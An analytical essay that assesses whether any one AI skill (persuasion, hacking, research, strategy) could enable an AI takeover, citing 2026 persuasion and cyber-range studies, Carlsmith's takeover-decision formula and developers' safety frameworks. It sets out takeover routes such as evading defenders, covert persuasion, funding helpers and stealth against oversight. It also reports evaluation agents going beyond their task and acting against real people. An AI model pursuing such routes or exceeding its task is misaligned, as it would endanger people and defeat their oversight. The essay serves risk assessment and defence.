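Bostrom's definition of the six "superpowers" listed earlier is far more demanding than those in most lists of dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, not just those of any individual person.

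Bostrom argues that an AI with one of these superpowers could often use it to gain the others. If it was superhuman at AI research, it could redesign itself to be good at everything else. If it was superhuman at strategy, it could get human programmers to work on improving it. It could also gain computing power and money by hacking, or use persuasion to recruit people. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* adds that an AI with plenty of money could probably get human AI researchers to work for it, even with only ordinary powers of persuasion. An AI could therefore get money by hacking, use it to hire researchers, and have them develop the skills it lacked.

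He is less sure about technology research. A narrow engineering AI might be possible, or superhuman engineering might require understanding vague requests, dealing with unexpected faults and obtaining materials. In that case, the single skill would already include several others.

In the boldest part of the argument, Bostrom says that above a fairly low threshold, a system's starting skills hardly matter, because it can plan how to develop the rest. But this applies only to a patient system with no intelligent opponents, which could take centuries if it had to. Once there are opponents, its skills relative to theirs matter too. The argument therefore supports the second claim much better than the third, unless the skill exceeds everything the rest of civilisation can do.

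Two participants in the reading group disagreed about whether one superhuman skill would be enough for a catastrophe. One worried that a trading program could gather trillions of dollars and use them to buy power. The other replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant. Money is also useful only while other people accept it, and they might stop accepting it if they saw what the AI was buying.

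The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's point that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis answers that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, so a big gain in intelligence may bring only a modest gain in power. An AI could then be much more intelligent than people but only modestly more powerful, as an elephant is compared with a mouse.

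### Persuasion

Persuasion would give an AI human helpers, who bring their own skills, physical labor, money and access. That makes it the easiest of the five skills to exchange for a range of others, if the AI can find the right people and keep them loyal.

The best evidence that AI is already superhuman at persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. They included 56 debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters also chose the topics and had paid time to research them.

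| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

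AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. An AI can keep up that pace in thousands of conversations at once, but its advantage may shrink in a phone call or a meeting, because nobody can speak that fast.

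The effects also faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed helpers for a year would probably have to keep persuading them.

A second experiment tested AI persuasion when people aren't paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

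The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did encounter a covert argument moved only about a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. The covert remarks had a median length of 54 words, against 212 in the open chats. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

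The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot subtle and didn't train it to persuade, so a company determined to manipulate its users could do more. Still, the experiment shows a tension between persuading people and staying unnoticed, and an AI planning a takeover would need to do both.

Neither experiment comes close to testing what a takeover would require. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is very different from copying a company's secret files for a machine. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also beat standard campaign advertisements, but such advertisements have small effects, so they aren't hard to beat.

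An AI could compensate for a low success rate by approaching more people, but then it would be more likely to get caught. If it asks 10,000 strangers to do something illegal and each has a 0.1 percent chance of agreeing, it can expect ten recruits. If 1 percent of the strangers report it, the authorities will also receive a hundred reports. The AI would do better to ask for things that seem harmless, such as receiving a parcel or renting a server, but ordinary human persuasion is enough for those.

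### Hacking

Hacking gives an AI computing power, money, secrets and control of machines without anyone's consent. It also comes closest to supporting the first claim, because damaging one weak point in a power grid or financial system could do great harm.

AI models' hacking ability improved very quickly in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports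 that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000. With only 12 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 20 percent, but that would hardly matter to an attacker who could afford so many attempts.

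The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An AI attacking a real company might face people who notice alarms, disconnect machines and change passwords while it works. According to an earlier account from the AI Security Institute, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The attacker also started with some access to the network.

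Those gaps may not last long. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, nearly a sixfold increase per year. The November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Breaking in is still a long way from lasting control. To take over, an AI would also have to:

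- stay in the network after defenders repair the flaw it used
- turn access into something it can use, such as computers that will run copies of it
- keep those computers supplied with power and spare parts
- survive a deliberate effort by governments and companies to remove it

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence about breaking in, but only weak evidence about all four of these. Suppose an AI has broken into 100 networks, and the defenders of each have a 10 percent chance per month of finding it. If the discoveries were independent, it would still be in about 28 networks after a year. But defenders share what they learn, and if the AI used the same flaw everywhere, one repair could remove it from nearly all of them. To stay in, the AI would have to find new flaws faster than people, using AI of their own, could fix them.

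Defenders have started to respond. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation. The agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Even after a warning, though, a hospital may take years to replace its old equipment.

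An accident at the AI Security Institute gives some evidence about how quickly people respond. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring, and that it was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. This response came only after the agents had acted, and the incident was one of several like it across the industry. The institute could also stop its own tests, but it would have had much more trouble stopping an AI that was already running on stolen computers.

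### Scientific research

A superhuman AI scientist could help a takeover by working out how to make new weapons, cheaper machines or better robots, but people or machines would still have to build them.

AI is much more advanced in scientific knowledge than in laboratory work, which still depends on people to build, stock and repair the equipment. An AI with no laboratory would need either the money to buy one or the ability to persuade someone to lend it one, as well as a plan for using the results.

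Titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who commented on Soares's post, argues that thinking harder can't remove the need for experiments. Solving the basic equations of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms could require storing more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against experiments. A plan to build new molecular machines would probably involve a lot of trial and error, which takes time and gives people more chances to notice. This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI designs a perfect weapon on its first attempt, but it is weaker against an AI that uses known technology or already works in a busy laboratory where failed experiments are routine.

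### AI research

AI research is the only one of the five skills that directly produces other skills. A system that was superhuman at it could, in principle, train itself or a successor to hack, plan and persuade. It would still need a lot of computing power, as well as data or practice for each new skill.

GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement shows that the skill is advancing, but not that a system can complete the exchange alone. The data on computing bottlenecks also do not show whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computers.

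The third claim looks stronger here than for the other skills, because an AI developer wants this exchange to happen. A model that makes the next model better at planning is doing the work it was given, so people have less reason to stop it than if it broke into a bank. The developer supplies the computers, pays the bills and deploys the result. The AI would only need to hide what it intended to do with the new skills, or to have no harmful intentions until later.

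But the work would happen on the developer's computers, where staff can examine it, test each new model and decide not to train the next one. The AI might also have a problem, because a more capable successor wouldn't necessarily share its goals.

An AI also can't fix a flaw it doesn't recognise. In titotal's example, a reasoner that is almost certain the Earth is flat won't become a good scientist by gathering evidence, because it will explain the evidence away with ever more elaborate conspiracy theories. Self-improvement should work best on skills with a clear score, such as coding, and worst on skills where mistakes take months to show up.

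### Strategy

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* makes the best case that superhuman strategy would be enough. It sets aside advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and manipulation beyond that of the best human con artist, all of which many readers find far-fetched. The AI keeps its speed, its memory and an ability to make plans too complicated for people. Nintil argues that these are enough for several dangerous scenarios, and compares the AI to an army, which can win without being better than its enemy in every respect.

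That is a good argument against requiring superhuman ability in every skill. It doesn't show that strategy alone is enough, because Nintil describes a hypothetical system that can do any mental task a living person can do, a hundred times faster, and so already has adequate hacking, persuasion and business skills. A system that was brilliant at strategy but hopeless at everything else would need somebody else to carry out its plan. The essay also gives its hypothetical system a hostile goal and no safeguards.

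What an AI can do also depends on its surroundings. Nintil points out that an AI in a data centre in the middle of the Amazon, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little, however clever it was. In modern societies, people rent computers to strangers and do much of their business through screens, where an AI can impersonate a person. Nintil therefore recommends making society more resilient as well as making AI safe.

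There is little direct evidence about AI strategy. Solving Zero Energy took hours of planning without a route laid out in advance, but the network had no active defenders. A takeover plan would have to keep working for months against opponents who were changing their own plans. It would also depend on some things that are impossible to work out in advance. As titotal notes, no amount of intelligence would let a system reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their chats.

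### The case that real systems will have flaws

According to titotal, very few possible minds could defeat humanity, and discussions of AI risk ignore this. They focus instead on goals, usually arguing that safe goals are such a tiny fraction of those an AI could have that developers will probably miss them. To show that the ability to defeat humanity is also rare, titotal points out that none of the eight billion human minds can conquer the world, although they are generally intelligent.

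Training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its job but leaves many others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and they didn't hurt his chess. titotal expects an AI to have serious flaws when it tries to conquer the planet, since nobody trains it to do that.

The next step is that power-seeking AI systems that can't win will sometimes attack anyway, partly to act before a stronger rival appears. Each failure would be a warning that leads to more monitoring, regulation and safety research. Humanity wins if these raise the difficulty of a takeover faster than AI improves.

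Critics reply that developers do train AI for many of the relevant skills. Developers want systems that can plan, run large organisations, manage people, protect networks, control machines and invent things. The critics also argue that taking over the world is much more like running a multinational company than playing chess. Defenders of titotal's view answer that no person is among the best at all of these skills, and that specialists will probably beat generalists among AI systems too.

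The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the critics on training. General-purpose models beat specialists at persuasion and broke into a network where no way in had been planted, and models that are good at one thing still tend to be good at others. Titotal's argument about flaws has better support, as the Go programs showed, though a flaw protects people only if they can find and exploit it in time.

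Specialisation may not help the defenders much either. In titotal's own prediction, future AI will consist of many specialised systems under a manager, just as a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer can together beat the best triathlete. The manager wouldn't need to be good at hacking or biology itself, because it could call on a system that was, provided that system followed instructions.

The warning shots also depend on many separate chances to fail. In one of titotal's illustrations, only one AI in a billion is able to take over, so many failures would come first. But AI systems aren't independent of one another, because a company can run millions of copies of one model, and if one copy is capable enough, the rest are too. The warnings themselves could also be terrible. titotal imagines a failed attack that kills ten million people, which is reassuring about extinction but would already count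 as a catastrophe on Sotala's definition.

### Ranking the five skills

None of the five skills would be enough by itself for an autonomous takeover at the levels AI had reached by December 2026. The table ranks them by how much else an AI would need, from least to most.

| Skill | What it delivers | What a takeover would still need | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI research | Other mental skills | Computing power, and a developer that keeps training and deploying its work | Tests and decisions before each new model |
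| 2. Hacking | Access, money, computers and secrets | A long-term plan, a way to survive discovery, and people or robots to maintain the hardware | Detection, repairs and disconnection |
| 3. Persuasion | Helpers, with their skills and access | A plan, a way to reach the right people, and secrecy | Reports from people who refuse or change their minds |
| 4. Strategy | A plan for getting everything else | Somebody or something to carry it out, and good information | Refusal to follow its advice |
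| 5. Scientific research | Designs for new technology | A plan, money, materials, laboratories and a way to use the results | Control of equipment, and the time that experiments take |

The top and bottom places are easier to defend than the middle. Hacking ranks above persuasion because people the AI has persuaded can change their minds or call the police, but an AI with one loyal and wealthy supporter might need less than an AI with a thousand stolen passwords. Strategy would move up if governments and companies got used to following an AI's advice without checking it. Scientific research comes last only because the AI is working alone. It could be the only capability missing for a state that already has the laboratories, the money and the plan.

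## Checking the list for routes nobody has thought of

None of the five skills was enough by itself in December 2026, but that judgement covers only the routes people have described. The weakest-link argument holds only if every route is closed, including those nobody has thought of. If an assessor lists six routes and finds that all six need a skill AI lacks, a seventh that doesn't need it may already be open.

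### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can foresee the result without knowing the route. For example, nobody can predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish without being as good at chess as it is, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they extend this to AI that acts in the real world, arguing that as a system gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals, even though its steps become harder to predict.

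According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the steps "hard calls" and the endpoint an "easy call". For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) adds that ignorance of the details doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as a lottery player who will either win or lose doesn't have a 50 percent chance of winning.

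Some of the certainty in these comparisons comes from evidence that doesn't exist for AI takeover. Physicists have tested the laws that melt the ice cube, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people, but there is no record of takeover attempts by superhuman AI. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with no money of its own and on computers that people can switch off, so a fairer test would give the human extra pieces.

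Yudkowsky and Soares welcome that test. They write in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* that a much stronger chess player can give up a rook and still win, so better thinking can make up for fewer resources. Programmers have adapted the chess program Leela to play with large handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report results against strong players.

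| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong amateurs and masters | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | International masters and grandmasters | Ahead against everyone except Jeffery Xiong, who won their match 20–14 |

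For decades, chess players wrongly thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game. People may similarly be underestimating how large a disadvantage a superhuman AI could overcome.

But the winner was no longer easy to predict. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at the slow time limit, a player of about international master strength would break even with an extra rook. Leela played about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones, and a gap that size would normally give the stronger player about 97 percent of the points. So to predict the winner, an observer has to know how big the handicap is and how long the human has to think. Chess programmers could measure both because the handicap versions of Leela had played more than a million games by December 2025. Nobody knows how big the AI's handicap would be in a takeover.

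Chess players know all the rules and can see every legal move. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a strong engine still surprises people, because they can't work out all the consequences of those rules. Outside chess, people don't know all the rules, so an AI could also find an option nobody knew existed, such as a new technology. That makes unlisted routes more likely. But luck and hidden information also play a larger part outside chess, and *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that luck or a small asymmetry is often enough for an ordinary person to beat a far more intelligent opponent. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that skilled agents steer away from chaos, as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it.

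The biggest problem with the chess comparison is that it assumes the AI is stronger overall, which the gating argument disputes. Stockfish is the stronger player by definition, since chess strength is a single rating based on who wins. An AI that is very good at hacking but very bad at long campaigns has no such rating. If it is stronger than humanity overall, an unlisted route probably exists. But whether it is stronger depends on which skills are necessary, and the chess comparison doesn't show which ones are.

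### Fewer skills, or different ones

An unlisted route might need much less than the listed ones. For example, Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems only about as capable as people could still defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in population and resources. Capability tests would give little warning of this, because they measure how well a system does a task, not how many copies are running or who controls the computers.

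A route might also work despite a weakness that tests do measure, just as chess engines beat the best players while misjudging some positions. A discussion of *Generalisation isn’t actually that important* mentions chess problems a couple of hundred moves long that people can solve and engines can't. A test made up only of these problems might rank Stockfish below a good human player, even though Stockfish would win their games. Low persuasion scores could mislead in the same way if the available route relies on paying people instead of persuading them.

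The list could also omit a capability that an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that AI models learn from experience when they repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. None of the four lists compared earlier includes this skill, yet an AI fighting a months-long campaign against people who adapt would probably need it. Newer models may do better, but assessors who didn't test for it would have expected the danger too early.

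Overlooked routes and overlooked requirements don't cancel out. A single overlooked route can bring the danger forward by itself, but an overlooked requirement delays it much only if nearly every route needs it. Suppose the known routes open in years 12 and 14, so the danger begins in year 12. If the first route turns out to need an extra skill that arrives in year 20, the danger date moves only to year 14, when the second route opens. If someone discovers a new route that opens in year 4, the date moves to year 4.

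### Requirements that hold for any plan

A defender of the gating argument can answer that nobody has to list the routes if they all share a requirement. In chess, for example, we know without examining any moves that a player with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however brilliant that player is. Vermeer's team looked for such requirements for human extinction, and the four conditions in Scientific American are meant to apply whichever weapon the AI chooses. A reasonable list for a takeover would be gaining resources, acting on the physical world, and avoiding being stopped.

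This is the best answer to the problem of unlisted routes, but it works only if the requirements exclude something. The need for resources excludes very little, because an AI can get them in ways that few assessors would have thought to list. For example, someone gave a language model an account on X under the name Truth Terminal, and it asked its audience for money to hire a server. It came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

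The need to act on the physical world is also a weak barrier. An AI could pay people, blackmail them, or take over machines already connected to the internet. This requirement would rule out a system that has no network connection and whose output nobody reads, but such a system would be useless to its owner.

Luuk's bottleneck of experiments exists because physical work takes time. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and compare it to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times as fast only cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they think an AI could also shorten the time spent on experiments, by getting more out of existing data or building a device that works whichever theory turns out to be right. They say engineers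 used the second method with the first GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

Their main historical example, the Human Genome Project, is less convincing because it finished only two years ahead of a fifteen-year plan. Better methods did produce most of the genome in the last two years, so the example shows both how much a good method can speed up research and how long people may take to develop one.

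The need to avoid being stopped rules out the most routes. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past, for instance with better security or with cheap AI models that monitor its messages. Billions of other capable AI agents might resist it too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side.

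Even this requirement doesn't apply if people hand over power willingly, because then nobody is trying to stop the AI. It also stops applying once an AI has secure control.

The more certain an assessor is that a requirement covers the unlisted routes, the less it usually helps predict when those routes will become possible. Almost any plan needs money, for example, but AI may already be able to get it. Earning a billion dollars by trading would be much harder to do and easier to forecast, but a plan that relies on donations doesn't require it.

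### How hard the technology is to build

Many of the surprises people worry about involve new technology, and some of that uncertainty is reducible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by JS Denain and Anson Ho, observes that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but seldom work out how difficult it would be to build molecular nanotechnology or a devastating new bioweapon. Denain and Ho propose that some researchers do the following:

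1. Define one technology precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run, and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those systems would take to build the technology, or what resources they would need.

This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out which fuels could get one there. In his equation, the speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by ln(starting mass / final mass). To gain 8 kilometres per second with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, a rocket has to start at about 7 times its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is about 3,000, which is impractical. Tsiolkovsky concluded that a rocket could reach space on liquid fuels but not on solid fuels such as gunpowder.

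He was right about gunpowder, but his calculation excluded only the solid fuels he knew about. Chemists invented better ones after 1903, and in 1961 an American rocket called Scout used nothing but solid fuel to put a satellite into orbit. Denain and Ho also admit that they chose successful forecasts to make their point.

They have a good answer to the objection that we can no more predict what a superintelligence would do than a beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts, could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter systems could surely do it too, even if nobody can foresee how. An assessor can use this argument to show that a route is open, but it is much less useful for showing that one is closed, because a smarter system might find a method the experts missed.

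### When an AI would think a takeover worth trying

An AI also has to choose an open route. In an essay written after his report on power-seeking, Carlsmith breaks that choice into parts that a rough formula can express. A takeover attempt is rational for the AI if:

p × (S − C) + (1 − p) × F > N

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is how much it values the power it would gain, C is how much it minds what it would have to do on the way, F is how much it values a failed attempt, and N is the value of its best alternative, such as continuing its work. The table uses invented values, with F = 0 and N = 50.

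| Type of AI | S | C | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly ambitious, with no inhibitions | 51 | 0 | 98 percent |
| Slightly ambitious, with mild inhibitions | 51 | 5 | It would never try |
| Very ambitious, with mild inhibitions | 1,000 | 5 | 5 percent |

The classic argument for AI takeover says that almost any goal is a little easier to achieve with control of the world. That reason gives an AI only the slight ambition in the first two rows, which leads to an attempt if success is nearly certain and the AI has so many ways to succeed that it can find one it doesn't mind using. Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends on takeover being very easy by many different paths. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would be in that position if AI improved very fast, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

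Unlisted routes therefore raise the AI's chance of success and may let it avoid its inhibitions. But people can reduce the danger without finding them all. Guarding the known routes lowers p, and training an AI to dislike deception raises C on any route that involves deceiving people, including routes nobody has described. The AI also has to think of an unlisted route before it can use it. None of this helps much against the very ambitious system in the last row, or against one that badly overestimates its chances.

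### Looking for what is missing

Red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker, are the most direct way to find missing routes. The assessors should write their list first and keep it from the team. They then tell the team which skills the AI has, according to their measurements, and which one it lacks, and the team tries to win without that skill. The team should include people who know about coups, fraud and supply chains as well as computers. AI models can also suggest routes with little effort. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o to improve on the villain's plan in an Avengers film, and it immediately gave them a long list of suggestions.

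Using two teams gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by seeing how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same formula works here:

estimated number of routes = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15, and the teams have found 14 of them. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30, and they have found 18. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same routes, so the true total is probably higher.

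An assessor can also check whether an old list covered what happened next. Bostrom's 2014 list, for example, omitted deception and an AI copying itself, but Shevlane and colleagues included both in 2023. An assessor could similarly check whether any list for 2026 included a model breaking into another company to cheat on a test.

Even after a careful search, the final estimate should state an allowance for unlisted routes. Suppose that 15 red-team plans look likely to succeed, and 3 of them use a route that wasn't on the assessors' list. A first guess is that the list misses 20 percent of the danger, though with only 15 plans the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. Suppose also that the total risk over some period would be 10 percent if AI had every skill, that all the listed routes need one particular skill, and that if AI lacks this skill, the risk from any route that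 needs it falls by 95 percent.

| How much of the unlisted risk needs the missing skill | Total risk if the list misses 20 percent | Total risk if the list misses 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Half of it | 1.5 percent | 2.9 percent |
| None of it | 2.4 percent | 5.3 percent |

If the list misses 20 percent of the danger and the unlisted routes don't need the missing skill, the world is only about four times safer without that skill, whereas an assessor who ignored those routes would say twenty times. With the unlisted routes included, even complete certainty that AI lacks the skill would lower the total risk only from 2.4 to 2 percent.

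## Using a missing capability as a safety argument

Developers usually apply the weakest-link argument to one model and one kind of harm at a time. They claim, for example, that they can release a model because it is too weak at hacking to make serious cyberattacks more likely. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm requires. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked.

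In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability arguments from control and trustworthiness arguments. A control argument relies on safeguards to stop the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause harm but consistently won't. An inability argument has to hold with every safeguard removed, so a refusal to answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. For this reason, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

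### Building the argument

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for cyberattacks, but the steps suit other harms too.

1. **Name the harm.** The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, someone who is not a technical expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. **Show that the harm requires the capability.** The developer looks for the easiest ways to cause serious harm, meaning those that need the least skill. If the model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones.
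3. **Choose tasks that stand for the capability.** The template uses puzzles in which the model has to find text hidden in a computer system. People with different levels of skill try the same puzzles, and their scores help to set the threshold.
4. **Try hard to bring the ability out.** Evaluators add tools, improve the instructions and train the model on examples, and stop only when further effort gains little.
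5. **Leave a margin.** The developer sets the threshold low enough that a somewhat better result in real use still wouldn't be dangerous.

The second step assumes that people and AI find the same things easy. That is doubtful because AI abilities are jagged. A model might fail at a simple confidence trick but find software flaws that experts miss. A developer therefore needs to test several kinds of attack, including some that seem too hard for the model.

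In the third step, a test that is easier than a real attack is the safer choice, because a model that fails it would probably fail at a real attack too. Failing a very hard test is much weaker evidence of this.

The size of the margin depends on how soon the developer will test again. Suppose a model's score on a skill rises by 3 points a month, the next test is four months away, and better tools might add another 8 points. The model should then score at least 3 × 4 + 8 = 20 points below the dangerous level. Developers seldom have numbers this precise. Anthropic dropped a fixed safety buffer from its policy in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

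The safety argument also works only if every step is true. If it rests on eight independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is only 66 percent. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities to claims.

They also accept that nobody can test for unforeseen kinds of attack, so the developer has to watch for new attacks after release and have a written plan for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. That plan doesn't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

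### Three skills for one threshold

OpenAI has applied a version of the weakest-link argument to hacking. It studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company tested each skill with a different benchmark, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It ruled out a High rating for earlier models because they fell short on at least one. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, wasn't consistent enough.

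GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three in February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High. But on the consistency benchmark, it scored 90 percent, compared with 87 for the old model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three successes out of 102, which could easily be luck. The gap was wider on simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one completed 8, though a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 tries.

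Other evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the threshold. Irregular, a security company, gave the model another set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This is the right response when a model fails one test but several others suggest danger.

### When one threshold is enough

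*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader inability argument, in which a developer lists several red lines and shows that the model has crossed none of them. The leading developers' frameworks work similarly. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Any one of these triggers protections | These have to occur together |
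|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, on OpenAI's reading of its own rule |
| Anthropic | Major help with known chemical or biological weapons, major help with novel ones, or automated research | Heavy reliance on the AI, extensive access to sensitive assets, and moderate capacity for both autonomous action and subterfuge |
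| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with weapons or cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or fast enough AI research | Stealth and situational awareness |

One capability is enough when the main worry is misuse, because people can supply what the model lacks. It is also enough for AI research, which could produce the other capabilities. The developers require a combination when they worry about a model working against them, since it would have to manage without willing human help. Under Google DeepMind's rule, for example, the model needs situational awareness to learn how people are overseeing it and stealth to evade them.

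Two of Anthropic's four conditions, reliance and access, describe how people use a model. The company could cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic says the safety case may rest heavily on capability limits while the risk is only just plausible. Later, the case will probably need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people.

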